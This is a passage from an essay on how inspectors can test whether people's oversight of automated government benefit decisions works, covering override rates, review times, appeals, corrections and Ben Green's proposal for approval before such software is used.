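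**Override rates.** Green notes that some official guidance treats decisions as fully automated if reviewers agree with the software too often. But an override rate is of little use to an inspector who doesn't know how often the software is wrong. Suppose three agencies each make 10,000 decisions, and reviewers at each agency override 1% of the software's decisions.

| Agency | Wrong before review | Overrides that were right | Errors missed | Errors created | Wrong after review |
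|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software, careful reviewers | 80 | 72 of 100 | 8 | 28 | 36 |
| Accurate software, overrides at random | 80 | 1 of 100 | 79 | 99 | 178 |
| Poor software, careful reviewers | 1,000 | 100 of 100 | 900 | 0 | 900 |

At the agency in the top row, 1% is fine, because the reviewers catch 90% of the errors and cut the total by more than half. In the bottom row it is alarming. Every override there was correct, but nine in ten errors still went out. When the software is wrong more often than reviewers override it, simple division gives an upper limit:

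**highest possible hit rate = override rate ÷ error rate**

If an automated system gets 10% of decisions wrong and reviewers override only 1% of decisions, they can't have caught more than 10% of the errors. These two rates can therefore be enough for an inspector to fail an agency, but not to pass it. The middle row has the same two rates as the top row, but its reviewers do more harm than good. To tell the two cases apart, the inspector has to check whether the overrides were right.

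Managers can produce any override rate by setting a quota, which staff can meet by changing trivial details. They can also make the error rate look low by rechecking decisions against the same data the software used. The inspector therefore needs a random sample of decisions and some fresh evidence, such as calls to employers. Green suggests that agencies also check overrides for racial disparities, since the overall rate could look acceptable even if reviewers give only some claimants the benefit of the doubt.

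Logs can record how long a caseworker had each file open and which documents she looked at. A very short time is strong evidence of rubber-stamping. If a file takes four minutes to read and she approved it after 72 seconds, she didn't read it. A long time proves much less, because she may have left the file open while doing something else. An agency can also add a timer that disables the "approve" button for ten minutes.

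An average review time can mislead here too. If caseworkers spend one minute on 90% of claims and 91 minutes on the rest, the average is ten minutes. The inspector should ask for the whole distribution and watch some reviews in person.

The inspector should look at how many people appeal, how many win and how long they wait, and should recheck a sample of refusals that nobody appealed. An agency can make its average wait look shorter by counting only finished cases. If it decides 90 appeals in 20 days each and leaves ten difficult ones undecided for a year, it can still report an average of 20 days. It can also close an appeal over a missing form and open a new one, so that the wait is counted from zero again. A low number of appeals can mean either that decisions are good or that nobody can find the appeal form, so the inspector should try to file an appeal.

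**Corrections.** For a sample of people who won, the inspector can check whether the money arrived, the debt disappeared from every record, and any seized tax refund came back. This check would have found Christian, the Michigan claimant whose benefits the state kept reducing after it had cleared her. An agency may mark a case as resolved when it sends the letter, so the inspector should look at bank payments and phone some of the claimants, then check again a few months later. The inspector should also ask what the agency did about other people with the same problem. Australian officials could have passed a check on individual corrections throughout Robodebt, because they dropped the debts of people who won.

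These tests mostly concern real-time oversight, which deals with single outputs before they do harm. Gaube and colleagues distinguish it from systemic oversight, in which someone watches results over days or weeks and changes the system, and from compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. An inspector could test a systemic overseer by feeding a false jump in refusals into a copy of the daily figures and timing how long it takes someone to ask to stop the run. The inspector should vary the fault, because an agency that learns which figure will change can set an alarm for that figure alone.

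Such inspections take a lot of staff time. Rechecking 400 refusals at half an hour each takes 200 hours, or more than five weeks for one inspector. A team of five could do about forty such checks a year if it did nothing else. New York's department reviewed the published audits of only 32 companies in two years, and those reviews were mostly paperwork. A regulator that can visit only a few organisations could choose some by complaints and others at random, so that an organisation nobody has complained about could still be inspected.

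### Green's alternative

Inspections find bad oversight after an agency has started using it. Green wants the agency to prove beforehand that its oversight works. He calls this institutional oversight, because it puts the burden on the people who choose the software instead of on the caseworker. The process has two stages and would apply to high-stakes government decisions.

The agency begins by justifying the software in writing. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the software was, and Green mentions critics who would include facial recognition and predictive policing. For other uses, the agency has to consider how much individual judgement the decision requires and how far it can trust the algorithm. That trust depends on rigorous tests for the specific task and on openness about the source code, training data and development process. The tests must be stronger when the stakes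 are higher.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mainly or alone | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

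The agency that refused the woman makes decisions that belong in different boxes. Fixed rules determine whether her income was below the limit, but the software relied on tax records that could be wrong, so that decision belongs in the top left box. Excusing a late claim takes judgement, and if the software is bad at recognising good reasons for lateness, a person should decide alone.

If people and software will work together, the agency must also show that people can oversee the software and that decisions improve. Green proposes quick experiments with members of the public, which can reveal basic problems cheaply, and then experiments with the staff who will use the software. The agency should adopt the software only if the results are good, and must keep monitoring how staff use it. Green assumes human oversight doesn't work unless the agency shows otherwise. None of the policies in his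 2022 survey required such a test before use.

At the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and waits for approval. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission to use surveillance technology. The council discusses the departments' reports at a public meeting. State and federal agencies could follow the procedure US agencies use for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how the final version responds to them. Courts can then review whether the agency took the comments seriously.

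If something later went wrong, a tribunal could compare the agency's explanation with the evidence it had published.

### Cost, delay and expertise

A basic test of human oversight needn't be expensive, even for a small agency. If 100 caseworkers each spend four hours on test cases at $40 an hour, their time costs $16,000. Designing the test and analysing the results would add to this. By comparison, Idaho owed the plaintiffs' lawyers more than $400,000 by 2016 for a case that was far from over. Agencies that buy the same software could share the costs of design and analysis, but only up to a point, because a reviewer's performance also depends on local workloads and targets.

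Delay is a more serious problem. Suppose software would cut an agency's wrongful refusals from 10,000 a year to 5,000. A six-month approval process would leave about 2,500 people with refusals that the software would have avoided. Vendors also update their products often, and an agency can't hold a public meeting about every update. The council could approve a range of changes in advance and require a new test only when an update alters how the software decides or what reviewers see. During the wait, the agency could also gather some of the evidence it needs by running the software alongside its staff without acting on the results.

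The delay is easiest to justify when nobody yet knows whether the software is better. Idaho's officials avoided a delay at the start by using a formula they hadn't properly tested, and the state has spent more than a decade trying to replace it.

Most city councillors can't evaluate a machine-learning model, and the agency or its vendor would write the report they read. Letting federal agencies label their own systems creates the same weakness. The council would therefore need an independent auditor who can repeat the tests. But some of the most important questions don't require much technical knowledge. The Idaho judge could see what was wrong with building a formula from a fifth of the records and never checking the results. A councillor could ask how many planted errors the caseworkers caught and how long they had for each case.

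Green admits that involving the public meaningfully in such decisions is still a challenge. Few people will come to a meeting about income-matching software, and those who do may care more about saving money than about wrongful refusals. Democratic approval gives limited protection to a small or unpopular group of claimants. In Idaho, the elected legislature made "health and safety" the standard for raising a budget without defining it, and the participants had to go to court to get a definition.
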